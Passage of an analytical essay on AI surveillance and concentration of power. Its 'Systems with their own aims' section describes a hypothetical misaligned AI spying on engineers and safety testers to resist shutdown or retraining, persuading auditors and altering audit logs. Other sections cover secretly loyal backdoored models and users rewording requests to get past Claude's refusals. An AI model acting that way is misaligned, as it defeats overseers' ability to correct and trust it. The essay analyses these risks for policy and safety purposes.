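| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed the gap slightly.

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from the amount of information it supplies. Its replies averaged 294 words and started in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell when a persuader's claims were false.

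The fourth experiment tested whether people would act. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised an extra 21.3 pence.

The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, in most cases about ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new decision about donating.

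This falls short of Amodei's fear that an AI that got to know people over years could be capable of "essentially brainwashing" many of them. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only single conversations with paid strangers, so they can't rule out that the effects of daily conversations would add up, which they list as a question for future research. They also warn that a persuasive AI may not reach many people, since it first has to get someone's attention for 15 minutes.

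Surveillance might not make the AI much more persuasive. In the experiments, researchers told it to provide information, not to exploit a file on each person. In 2025 Hackenburg and others reported in *Science* that tailoring arguments to individuals helped much less than training and prompting a model to persuade. Writing replies faster probably wouldn't help either, because people already need over a minute to read a 294-word reply. A superintelligence would have to choose better arguments, and nobody knows how much better they can get.

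Surveillance would help a superintelligence more in deciding whom to approach and when than in persuading them. It would also uncover secrets the system could use for blackmail, so if it knew about an official's affair, it could threaten to expose him instead of trying to change his mind.

### The comparison with a leading agency

| Stage | Leading agency in 2026 | What more intelligence should add | What is conjecture |
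|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Cable taps, legal orders, hackers and foreign partners | More software flaws, found faster | Entry to any computer in the world |
| Collection | Some whole countries' calls, and bulk internet traffic kept for limited periods | Better choices about what to keep | Billions of phones recording unnoticed |
| Reading | Linguists and analysts, with growing help from AI; most bulk data unread | Fewer errors, more languages and a better grasp of hints | Always knowing when "sofa" means rifles |
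| Linking | Official identity records, spread over separate networks | Matches that rest on many weak clues | Naming people who leave almost no records |
| Prediction | Ranking existing suspects; poor at finding attackers in a whole population | Earlier warnings and fewer missed patterns | Knowing what one person will do in five years |
| Action | Its government's police, courts, borders and armed forces | Better plans and more persuasive messages | Lasting changes to most people's loyalties |

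The agency's lead in access and action comes from the state behind it, and the AI's advantages are mostly in the middle of the table. An agency that owned a superintelligence would have both sets of advantages. The NSA's experiments with Mythos suggest that this combination is more likely than competition between the two.

### One system with everything

Intelligence agencies can fail to share information they already hold. In early 2000 the CIA learned that one al-Qaeda suspect had an American visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles. It didn't put them on a watchlist until August 2001, and both took part in the September 11 attacks. A system that held the records of every agency, airline and landlord could have connected the two men to each other and to their flying lessons. But it would also have held records of many other pairs of men with odd travel histories, so the connection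 looks easier in hindsight than it would have been at the time.

Such a system could find links that no analyst would think to look for. It might hold a Dubai bank's record of the payment as well as the clerk's call and the report about his cousin, which sit on separate NSA networks. No single record is suspicious enough to justify opening the next one, but a system that held all three could compare them without first needing grounds for suspicion.

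With enough computing capacity, it could also pay attention to everyone, which even the Stasi had too few officers to do. Divided equally among everyone alive, the estimated 432 trillion tokens that all AI providers process each day would come to about 53,000 per person. That is enough to read everything a person says in a day and think about it briefly, or to look at about 50 camera frames. Watching everyone constantly would require far more chips. Without them, the system would have to ignore most people most of the time.

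The most important difference may be that the system could run tests. Spies sometimes find a leaker by giving each suspect a slightly different version of a secret and waiting to see which one gets out. A system that could message people could do this cheaply and on a huge scale. Suppose one of 1,000 port workers is warning smugglers about inspections. The system tells half of them about a fake inspection and watches whether the smugglers react, then splits the remaining suspects again:

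rounds needed = log₂(number of suspects) = log₂(1,000) ≈ 10

Each round halves the list, so ten rounds would leave one name. Real tests would be less reliable, because workers gossip and smugglers sometimes change plans for other reasons. Repeating each round would correct some of the resulting errors.

Agencies can rarely find out whether a prediction that led them to flag someone was right, and tests would partly solve this problem. A system could offer the clerk another shipment and see whether he takes it. But the offer might also tempt an honest man who needs money. A system that tested millions of people this way would create some of the crimes it detected and record them as successes.

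### Bostrom's freedom tags

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) sets out the best-known scheme for watching everyone. Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. So far, humanity hasn't drawn a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. One of his examples is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and batteries. If more than one person in a million wanted to destroy a city whatever the punishment, deterrence would fail, and governments would have to prevent every attempt.

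In Nick Bostrom's hypothetical "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and sends suspicious cases to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches the feed and can speak to the wearer or send a drone or the police. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both software and people monitor the officers for abuse.

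Bostrom writes that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1% of world GDP. The $140 is a hypothetical price, not an estimate. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would be about $1.1 trillion. That was about 1.2% of world GDP at market exchange rates, and under 1% only after adjusting for price differences between countries.

Using a cheap model to read one frame every ten seconds from a single camera costs about $315 a year at the $0.10 price used earlier. A tag has several cameras and needs a data connection, so $140 is too low today. But if prices fell by a factor of 1.7 a year, the cost of reading one camera's frames would drop below $140 within two years.

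Accuracy would be a bigger problem than cost. One person in a million is about 8,200 people worldwide, each able to destroy a city. A system that stopped 99% of them would still miss 82. Bostrom thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. That would put about 820,000 innocent people in prison, and to stay within that ratio, the system could wrongly flag no more than one person in 10,000.

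Bostrom acknowledges that he says almost nothing about the possible downsides, and that this doesn't mean he considers them weak. He later told Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance", but describes what stabilising such a world would take. Brewer's *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* (2022) weighs the costs and benefits and concludes that worldwide real-time surveillance isn't a good idea as things stand. That seems right, because the scheme makes sense only if a black ball exists, and a government that built it early would have the tags whether or not one ever appeared.

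Ordinary AI and many thousands of officers could run the scheme without a superintelligence, though they would do it badly. A superintelligence would mainly replace the officers, who are expensive and tire of routine surveillance. It would also remove people who might refuse to make an arrest.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, question the idea of superintelligence itself. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* treats AI as an important technology that people will adopt gradually and can control. They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" (quoted in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply). They instead split intelligence into capability and power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Capability is what a system can do at a task, and power is the ability to change the world around it.

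In surveillance, a model that translates Balochi perfectly has a capability, while a court order that makes a phone company hand over the recordings is power. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that it makes no sense to compare AI with people who have no tools. A superintelligent spy would face counter-intelligence officers with excellent AI of their own.

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction looks weak now that an AI has won the Metaculus Cup, although human teams with good tools might still keep up. The persuasion experiments are weaker evidence against the other prediction, because giving a charity part of a £1 bonus is hardly acting against one's interests.

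Their doubts apply most to an AI that has to win power for itself. If a government connects the system to its cables and follows its advice, the government supplies the power, and it matters much less whether "superintelligence" is a coherent idea.

### Limits that better reasoning can't remove

A theorem from information theory, the data-processing inequality, sets the first limit. Let X be a fact, such as what the clerk's cousin meant, let Y be the recording of the call, and let Z be any conclusion that a system draws from Y alone. Then:

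I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. No amount of analysis can make the conclusion reveal more about the fact than the recording did. If the cousin would have used exactly the same words and tone about a real sofa, even a perfect listener couldn't tell whether he meant one. A superintelligence can get closer to this limit than people do, and it can look for more data. If the two men agreed on the code word in a room with no devices, it would have to work from whatever happened afterwards.

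Good encryption would also limit a superintelligence. A common type has 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, or about 10⁷⁷. A billion machines that each tried a billion billion keys a second would take about 4 × 10⁴² years to try them all, and intelligence doesn't make guessing faster. It could help to find a mathematical shortcut, since nobody has proved that there isn't one. Security proofs, such as the one for Signal's protocol, rely on the assumption that certain problems are hard. Only the one-time pad, which needs a random key as long as the message, is provably unbreakable. But an agency that can read a device's screen rarely needs to break the encryption, and a superintelligence would presumably read the screen too.

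Chaotic systems limit forecasts. In these systems small errors grow quickly, so that a tiny mistake about today's weather spoils the forecast for next month. If an error doubles at regular intervals:

useful forecast length = doubling time × log₂(largest acceptable error ÷ starting error)

If the error in a political forecast doubled every month, data a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only about ten months. Nobody has measured a doubling time for politics, and it may not have one, but small accidents clearly matter. In Sarajevo in 1914, Archduke Franz Ferdinand's driver took a wrong turn and stopped near the man who then shot him.

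This limit protects people less than it might seem to, because a system that watched them continuously and could intervene would need only short forecasts to control them. A shepherd can't predict where each sheep will be in an hour, but he can keep the flock in the field by watching it and sending the dog.

Network delay hardly limits surveillance, because light in a fibre-optic cable takes about a tenth of a second to reach the other side of the world. Moving the data is harder, since copying all internet traffic to one place would mean carrying everything a second time. This is partly why the NSA kept XKEYSCORE's data near where it collected it. A global system would probably consist of many copies of the AI, each near its own data, that sent one another summaries. Each copy would have to decide what to pass on. For example, the copy in Karachi would have to decide whether to tell the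 copy in Dubai about a remark about a sofa. This is a milder form of the problem intelligence agencies have when they keep information in separate compartments.

Deception would get harder for most people but remain possible for governments. A general who wanted to fake an invasion would have to make the fake radio messages match fuel purchases, soldiers' phone locations and satellite images. A single agency might see only one of these, but a system with all of them would detect any mismatch. Another government could still break into some of the sources and plant false records that matched each other, and the system's inferences from those records would then be wrong too. Ordinary people would often do better to leave their phones at home than to lie, although a person without a phone can also attract attention in a crowd of people who have them.

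Rival AIs could be the most effective limit on what one country's AI can do to another country. Amodei argues that only comparably powerful AI can defend against powerful AI, and worries that the leader could get further ahead because each generation of AI helps to build the next. This is less likely if Kapoor and Narayanan are right that others catch up within months. Even then, Amodei points out, several governments with equally good AI could block each other's spying and still watch their own citizens, who would have nothing comparable to defend themselves with.

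### Systems with their own aims

This section has so far assumed that the superintelligence works for someone. A system that serves a government or company watches the people its owner is interested in, such as smugglers, critics or customers. The danger to everyone else depends on what the owner wants, what the law allows and what mistakes the system makes. For example, if the owner asks it to find "threats to stability" and it includes a strike over wages, the strikers may suffer even though the owner never meant to target them.

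A system that pursued its own ends would probably watch far fewer people. It would care most about those who could switch it off or retrain it, perhaps a few thousand engineers, safety testers, data-centre staff and officials. It wouldn't face the base-rate problem, because it could look up who they were. Their emails might show which tests they were planning and which of them already doubted that the tests were necessary. Hackenburg and colleagues note that misaligned AI systems, whose aims conflict with what people want from them, could use persuasion on their auditors. An AI that had read an auditor's private messages would know which arguments to try first.

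This kind of system would start at a disadvantage because it couldn't send a court order to Google or have anyone arrested, and it would have to hide its actions from its own operators. It would depend on access that it stole or that people had given it for another purpose, so the second case is worse if the first has already happened. For example, a government that connected an AI to every phone network to catch smugglers would also have connected it to the phones of its own engineers.

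The safeguards also differ. Warrants and courts restrain an owner, and audit logs help catch him if he breaks the rules. These measures do little against a system that can alter the logs, so it is safer to withhold some of its access from the start. An owner might not notice that his system was hiding its own aims, because such a system would have every reason to keep catching smugglers. He would have to spot, among billions of routine queries, that it kept returning to one safety tester's email.

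## How AI surveillance could concentrate power

A ruler whose AI obeys him needs fewer people for surveillance work such as transcribing calls, and people, unlike the AI, may refuse to do it. In September 2014, 43 veterans and reservists of Israel's Unit 8200 announced in a public letter that they would no longer take part in its work against Palestinians. They said the unit collected details of innocent people's illnesses, debts and sexual orientation, which Israel could use to pressure them into becoming informers.

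### Replacing the people who cooperate

The argument that AI surveillance concentrates power goes like this:

1. Watching and controlling a population takes many people, as it did for the Stasi.
2. Some of them refuse orders, leak secrets or sympathise with the people they watch, so a ruler has to keep most of them reasonably content.
3. AI can do much of their work.
4. AI can also watch far more people than they could, so it finds opponents before they organise.
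5. The ruler then depends on fewer people and can ignore what everyone else wants.

Refusal has mattered in democracies too. In 1972 the White House gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the US tax authority, a list of President Nixon's political opponents to investigate. Walters locked it in his safe and did nothing. Leaks depend partly on how many people know. If each of *n* people has a chance *p* of exposing a secret programme in a given year, and they decide independently:

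chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each staff member has a 0.1% chance of leaking in a given year, a programme with 1,000 staff has a 63% chance of a leak that year, while one with 20 staff has a 2% chance. The real difference is probably smaller, because each of the 20 would know more. But a ruler can choose 20 people much more carefully than 1,000.

I think the third step is the weakest, because AI can replace some helpers much sooner than others. Language models can replace informers and analysts, but not riot police. The Stasi knew a great deal about the protests in Leipzig in October 1989, but when about 70,000 people marched through the city on the 9th, the security forces let them. Better surveillance probably wouldn't have changed that, because the regime lacked commanders willing to order an attack.

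Finding opponents early partly gets around this, because breaking up a group chat takes only a few officers. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much can depend on one person. In his example, 100 people are in a square. The first will riot whatever happens, the second will join if one person has started, the third if two have, and so on, until all 100 are rioting. If the police arrested the second person beforehand, the first would riot alone and nobody else would join. In a real crowd, several people would be equally ready to join, so one arrest would rarely be enough, and the police would have to know whom to arrest.

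A ruler who no longer needs informers because AI does the surveillance still needs people to grow food, run power stations and pay taxes, and those people can strike. They would lose this protection only if AI also took over most of their jobs.

### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research group Forethought, gives the fullest version of the argument. It argues that seizing power has always required help, whether from soldiers in a military coup or from officials and judges when an elected president dismantles the checks on him. If AI systems do their jobs, whoever controls the systems no longer needs those people's consent. The report is mainly about future AI that surpasses human experts at skills such as planning, hacking and designing weapons.

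It describes three dangers. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI that is openly loyal to him. Someone at an AI company might train a model to be secretly loyal to them, and the model might pass this loyalty on as it helps train its successors. A small group could also keep the most capable models for itself and use them to plan while nobody else has anything similar.

Surveillance would help the plotters at every stage, for instance by showing them which generals would resist, but it can also expose them. A traditional plotter has to sound out colleagues, any of whom might report him or have a tapped phone. If he plans with an AI instead, no colleague can inform on him, and the best remaining evidence may be in the AI's logs. An independent body that could read those logs would have a good chance of catching him, unless he also controlled the logs.

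These dangers depend on armies and governments handing important jobs to AI without keeping people in place who can stop it. Generals have good reason not to make themselves unnecessary, though they might accept that risk if a rival army were adopting AI faster. The report recommends that developers audit models for hidden loyalties and train them to refuse to help with coups. It also recommends spreading control of military AI among several people.

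### Could a dictatorship last?

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan examines how long an extreme dictatorship could survive. He notes that the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century killed over 100 million civilians but needed only a small fraction of that brutality to keep power. They used most of it to turn ordinary people into willing servants. By that standard, a ruler who only wants to stay in office needs much less from a surveillance system than Stalin did.

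The main totalitarian regimes didn't last long. In a preview of his chapter for Econlib (2005), Caplan noted that killing inside the Soviet Union fell sharply after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let people in China return to fairly normal lives after Mao. He concluded that a totalitarian system's survival depends mainly on choosing a successor who still believes in it. This is hard for a regime with free neighbours, because it has to let its future leaders learn about the outside world or fall behind. He therefore feared world government most, along with any technology that helped with succession. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, lists better surveillance among the developments he thought could make such a regime stable.

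AI could help a regime vet its future leaders. There might be only fifty serious candidates, so the ruler could have a model read everything they write and listen to everything they say. But Khrushchev served Stalin loyally for decades before denouncing him in 1956, and no system can detect a change of mind that hasn't happened yet. An AI that kept enforcing a ruler's wishes after his death would solve this problem more completely. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that sufficiently advanced AI could preserve an institution's goals for millions of years, because digital copies can check one another for changes. Nobody has built such a system, and today's models can't reliably follow their instructions for a week.

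Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He admitted, in a passage that Econlib (2008) reprinted, that this took guesswork. The estimate predates language models and has no track record to test it against, so it is best read as a sign that Caplan took the danger seriously.

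### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence on AI and political control comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). *AI-tocracy* compares Chinese police purchases of facial-recognition software with local protests and other unrest. MIT News counts 9,267 such incidents between 2014 and 2020.

Police bought more of the software after unrest. When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies, purchases in the next quarter were 0.20 standard deviations higher. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, which suggests the police were reacting to it.

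A local economic slump or some other factor might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To address this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects how easily people can protest. On days when there was unrest elsewhere in China, the chance of it spreading to a given city depended partly on local conditions such as rain and thunder. When they counted only the unrest that the weather explained, the effect on purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

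The researchers also tested whether the software worked. Weather that tends to bring on unrest had less effect on unrest in areas where the police had already bought more of the software. Other government departments' AI purchases made no such difference, so the result probably wasn't just due to some areas being richer. The researchers say they aren't claiming that China's political stability comes mainly from AI.

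I have one doubt about the second result. The data on unrest comes from news reports, so a police force that got better at keeping protests out of the news would appear to have prevented them. The researchers do give evidence that censorship doesn't explain a different finding, the rise in purchases.

The study is also relevant to whether AI replaces people. Agencies that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer police and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. This is the closest to direct evidence for the third step of the argument, but it doesn't show that those agencies depended less on their staff's loyalty, and people in desk jobs can leak secrets too, as Snowden did.

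Repression also helped the industry. Within two years of getting its first police contract in an area with above-average unrest, a company was producing 48.6% more software, including products for ordinary businesses. Such companies became three times as likely to start exporting, so other governments may end up with the tools that one government pays for.

In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2021) found that local governments in China arrested more political activists and spent less on public goods after their counties introduced digital surveillance. Xu argues that a government has to keep everyone fairly happy when it can't tell who its opponents are, but that once it can identify them, it can punish them and spend less on everyone else.

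### Effects on the people being watched

Surveillance can also weaken opposition by making people distrust one another. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) compares neighbouring East German counties on either side of a district border. These counties could have very different numbers of Stasi informers because each district office ran its informers somewhat differently. After reunification, people in counties that had had more informers trusted other people and institutions less, and had lower incomes and higher unemployment.

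AI surveillance might not damage trust between people the way informers did. An informer could be a colleague or a brother-in-law, so people had good reason to distrust everyone they knew. Someone who learns that a machine reads their messages may distrust their phone and still trust their brother-in-law. But if AI assistants can pass on group chats, people may start to wonder whether their friends' settings allow it.

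Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016), the best-known study of self-censorship, tracked views of 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles before and after the Snowden leaks of June 2013. Views fell immediately by nearly 30% and then kept declining, while less sensitive articles showed no similar drop.

The fall may have other causes. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had probably raised interest in terrorism just before the leaks, so some of the fall may have been a return to normal. The view counts also left out Wikipedia's mobile site while many readers were moving to phones, although the comparison with other articles should correct for much of this. Marthews and Tucker found a smaller fall in Google searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the government. Together, the studies make some chilling effect likely, but 30% is probably too high an estimate.

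### What Anthropic found

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several governments and their contractors using its Claude models for surveillance. Anthropic is the only source for these cases. It can see what people asked Claude to do, but often not what happened afterwards. It also has an interest in showing that it catches misuse, though it admits several failures in the report.

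In Mali, one consultant used Claude to build Lakana 360, a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. It covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks and collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise a voice across different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption and guess when people are meeting in secret. A language model writes a dossier on any phone number an officer enters, and the consultant had the warrant requirement for these dossiers removed.

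So one person and an AI did the engineering for a system that covers most of a country. That work would once have taken a team, and any member might have objected to removing the warrant check. Running the system still depended on other people, because Mali needed its phone companies' data and somebody to act on the dossiers.

A Chinese operation that monitored religious leaders is closer to the predicted kind of replacement. According to Anthropic, a single office now produces thousands of investigations a month, work that many teams of analysts used to do. One operator seems to have compiled files on Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterians, Tibetan Buddhists and Falun Gong at the same time. Each file listed the target's scandals and anything that might give the state leverage.

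One full-time person checking 3,000 files a month would have about three minutes for each. Many of the files probably contain mistakes. The report gives no staff numbers from before or after the change, so the size of the saving is unclear.

An organisation in Iran used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and named 39 opposition accounts. It claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a year. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) concludes that spying on dissidents and journalists is getting easier as models improve. That seems right for work like this, which needs only public posts and a subscription.

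### Can an AI refuse?

If AI replaces people who might have refused, it matters whether the AI refuses. Claude sometimes refused, turning down requests to plan covert interrogations of Uyghurs in Syria and explicit requests from Iranian units to profile people. But it often helped the Iranian units when they asked for software instead, including a browser extension that secretly collected people's identities. Claude also refused to write a report for a Chinese user on suppressing unrest. When he reworded the request, Claude gave him guidance that named ten private citizens to "control".

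A human analyst who refused a request would remember it and might warn colleagues, but a model normally has no memory of it in a new conversation, so a user can keep trying until something works. The company that runs the model can keep a record, though, and Anthropic banned the accounts. The bans achieved little in Mali, where the finished platform runs on local models that Anthropic can't switch off. Refusals therefore offer the most protection when only a few companies have models good enough for the job, which is no longer the case for writing dossiers.

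### "Catch and Revoke"

In March 2025 American officials told reporters about "Catch and Revoke", a State Department programme to find student visa holders who appeared to support Hamas or other groups that the United States considers terrorist. The programme would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of visa holders. Later that month Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said he might have revoked more than 300 visas.

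One of them belonged to Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student whom masked officers arrested near Boston. The main public evidence against her was an opinion article she had co-written for her student newspaper, criticising the university's response to the war in Gaza. Her name was on the article, so finding her didn't require AI.

At a trial in July 2025, an immigration official testified that his team had received more than 5,000 names to look into, most of them from Canary Mission, a website that publishes profiles of pro-Palestinian activists. A private group, rather than the government's software, therefore seems to have done much of the searching, and the role of AI in the arrests remains unclear. The programme is better evidence that a democratic government wanted to use AI against political speech than that AI made the arrests possible.

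Ball (2026), in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, imagines a much more capable version. In this scenario, the FBI runs hundreds of AI personas that spend months earning activists' trust, then join the Signal and Telegram groups where they plan protests. Other systems match the groups' members to data the government has bought. Before a protest begins, the police know who the protesters are and are ready for mass arrests. Ball, who worked on the Guardian's Snowden stories, says all the technology for this already exists, so only policy and budgets prevent it.

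Some evidence supports the part of Ball's scenario about personas. Anthropic found that people linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group, the Mojahedin, had Claude read about 8,400 of a real activist's Telegram posts, copy his style and hold political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise this. But Ball goes too far in saying that peaceful protest of the kind seen in Minneapolis would become impossible, because arresting thousands of people takes officers, cells and judges, which the AI in his scenario doesn't provide.

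### Reasons the argument might fail

Rulers often have poor information because people are afraid to tell them the truth, and surveillance gives people another reason to hide their opinions. The blog Bayesian Investor (2008) cites Caplan's claim that totalitarian regimes are less likely to foresee disasters but in some ways better equipped to deal with those they take seriously.

AI can also produce reports that confirm what rulers want to believe. One Chinese contractor in Anthropic's report had Claude write briefings that put scare quotes around phrases such as "human rights violations" and presented foreign criticism as hostile. An official who read only those briefings would learn who the critics were but little about whether their criticism was justified.

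China's protests against Covid restrictions in November 2022 suggest that this objection is only partly right. People in one of the most closely watched populations in the world protested in several cities at once, apparently to the government's surprise. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, but police also used phone data to track down some of the people who had been there. Surveillance didn't prevent the protests, but it made punishing people for them easier, which can be enough to keep a ruler in power for a long time.

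Another objection is that bureaucracies use tools badly. Ball quotes the philosopher Seth Lazar, who says that individual rights are surviving for now only because of "the good fortune of incompetence". Two of the Iranian units, for example, shared no code or staff and separately used Claude to fix the same problems with the same central database. But they did fix them, and AI is quite good at repairing clumsy software, so it may remove some of the incompetence that protects people. Incompetence also hurts some people whom a better system would have left alone.

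AI can also help citizens, journalists and overseers. An inspector could use a model to check the FBI's stated reason for each of the 7,413 search terms for Americans that it reported in 2025. If each reason took 500 tokens, even a model priced at $4 per million tokens could read them all for about $15. But the inspector would first need the records, and the FBI decides much of what goes into them. The low cost of reading helps whoever already has the data, usually those doing the surveillance. Company logs are a partial exception, as Anthropic's own investigation shows.

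Surveillance also does some good. Piza, Welsh, Farrington and Thomas (2019) reviewed 40 years of research on security cameras and found that crime fell by about 13% in areas with cameras compared with similar areas without them. The effect was largest in car parks, and cameras had no significant effect on violent crime. They worked better with active monitoring, which AI could make affordable. A government can get most of this benefit without reading private messages or recording who attends protests, so the evidence supports cameras in car parks much more than it supports Lakana 360. Only an argument like Bostrom's, about preventing the destruction of civilisation, would justify something that intrusive.

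### Who could hold the power

| Holder | What it has | What it would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| A state | Access to networks, legal powers, police and an army | Honest information, enough chips, and control over people who might refuse to use force |
| An AI or phone company | The best models, its users' data and control over updates | Police, courts and any way to resist a government that can arrest its managers |
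| A small group within a state | Some of the state's systems and the authority to give orders | Enough loyal people or machines to act on what it learns, and legal cover if others find out |
| A small group within a company | Influence over how a model behaves, perhaps before anyone else can use it | Force, unless an army or government already depends on the model |

States are the greatest danger at present. Every case so far of AI surveillance leading to arrests or worse involves a government, because only governments had the police to act on it. Mali's example suggests that a state no longer needs to be rich or technically advanced to build such a system, as long as it can order its phone companies to cooperate.

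A company on its own is much less dangerous. It could learn embarrassing facts about the politicians who regulate it, and even a rumour that it had done so might make them more cautious. But if it tried to blackmail many of them, one would probably go to the police. A company can also restrain a government by refusing to supply it, as Anthropic tried to do in its contract dispute with the Pentagon. The government can then look for another supplier or a model it can run itself.

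AI makes the biggest difference to a small group within a state, because the group would need fewer people to cooperate. Nixon's White House needed a tax official to investigate its list of opponents, and he refused. If an AI system had been running the audits and accepted instructions from the White House, nobody would have had to agree, and perhaps nobody else would have known. The system wouldn't need to be superintelligent, as long as it had access to the records and no independent person had to approve the search.

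A small group within a company would have to wait for others to give its model power. Three engineers who secretly trained a model to favour them would gain little while people used it only to write emails. If the tax authority, the police and the army later adopted the same model, the engineers could have more influence than a minister. The change would be hard to detect, because the model could behave normally until it received a particular instruction. But the engineers would have to deceive the colleagues best qualified to catch them, who might find the change because they have access to the training data.

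## Laws and contracts that limit AI surveillance

If software takes over the work of officials who might refuse an order, as Johnnie Walters did, legal limits on what the software can search matter more. Most American surveillance law dates from before software could interpret text, and it restricts how the government gets data much more than how it uses data it already has.

### Phone records and the Fourth Amendment

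The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police usually need a warrant from a judge, who must find good reason to think the search will turn up evidence of a crime. But in the 1970s the Supreme Court decided that people give up this protection for information they hand to a company, such as their bank records or the phone numbers they dial. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. Taken literally, it would let the government read anyone's Gmail without a warrant, because the messages are stored on Google's servers.

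The Court began to limit the doctrine for digital records in 2018. In *Carpenter v. United States*, it held that police need a warrant to get a week or more of a suspect's location records from a phone company. Such records reveal far more than a bank statement, and people don't really choose to share them, since it's hard to live without a phone.

The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, the police had no suspect, so they got a warrant requiring Google to produce data on every phone within 150 metres at around that time. After two rounds of narrowing, Google named three users, including Okello Chatrie. The government argued that obtaining a couple of hours of location data was too limited to count as a search, and that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's Location History feature. The Court rejected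 both arguments by six votes to three. Location History recorded a phone's position about 720 times a day, to within 20 metres, and Google had warned Android users that their devices wouldn't work correctly without it.

The ruling probably won't help Chatrie, because the police had a warrant. Courts usually admit evidence gathered in good faith under a warrant, even a faulty one, according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). The Court did not decide whether a warrant covering everyone near a crime can ever be valid. Google says it can no longer answer geofence requests because it moved Location History onto users' devices in July 2025.

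*Chatrie* may matter more for other kinds of data. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, read the ruling as depending on how revealing the data is and whether the user shared it because they wanted the company to see or use it. Chatbot logs are clearly revealing, but the second factor is harder to judge because someone who asks ChatGPT about a rash wants OpenAI's model to read the message, though not OpenAI's staff. Police could also ask a chatbot company to name everyone who had typed a certain question, and the Court didn't say when that would be legal.

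Laperruque and Ringrose think the ruling ends the third-party doctrine for digital services like these. The doctrine probably still applies to plain call records, because the Court distinguished location data from phone numbers and bank records instead of overruling the older cases.

The Fourth Amendment also generally doesn't protect foreigners abroad, such as the clerk in Karachi. It is also unclear how far it limits what the government does with messages it already has. In a ruling that became public in January 2025, a federal judge in New York held that the FBI should have had a warrant to search Section 702 data for the messages of a man living in Brooklyn, but that ruling doesn't bind other courts.

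### Buying data without a warrant

*Carpenter* and *Chatrie* were both about data that the government forced a company to hand over. Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* points out that neither case decided whether the government can buy the same data from a broker.

The law review article *End-Running Warrants* quotes the government's position that *Carpenter* doesn't require a warrant for buying commercial data for intelligence purposes. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute that opposes such purchases without a warrant, explains that a 1986 privacy law stops some companies from selling customers' data to the government, but not from selling it to brokers, who can resell it to the government. According to This Week in Security, the FBI now buys location data, although a former director had said it wasn't using any.

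ICE argues that its purchases raise no constitutional problem because the records carry advertising identifiers instead of phone numbers. That argument is weak because a few points from a phone's location trail are usually enough to single out its owner. A better argument against requiring a warrant is that advertisers and foreign spies can buy the same records, so the FBI could learn less without one than any private buyer. But the Fourth Amendment exists to restrain those who, unlike advertisers, can arrest people or cancel their visas.

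Laperruque and Ringrose think *Chatrie* lays the foundation for also requiring warrants when agencies buy data, but they don't expect the courts to settle the question soon. People rarely find out that an agency has bought their data, so few can sue. Cases also take years, and the warrant in *Chatrie* was seven years old by the time of the ruling.

### Section 702 and Executive Order 12333

Congress failed to agree on Section 702 in the spring of 2026. KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026), which carries NPR's reporting, reports that Republican defections blocked a five-year renewal and an 18-month one in April. Congress passed two short extensions instead. The main dispute was whether agencies should need a court's approval before searching the stored messages for information about an American.

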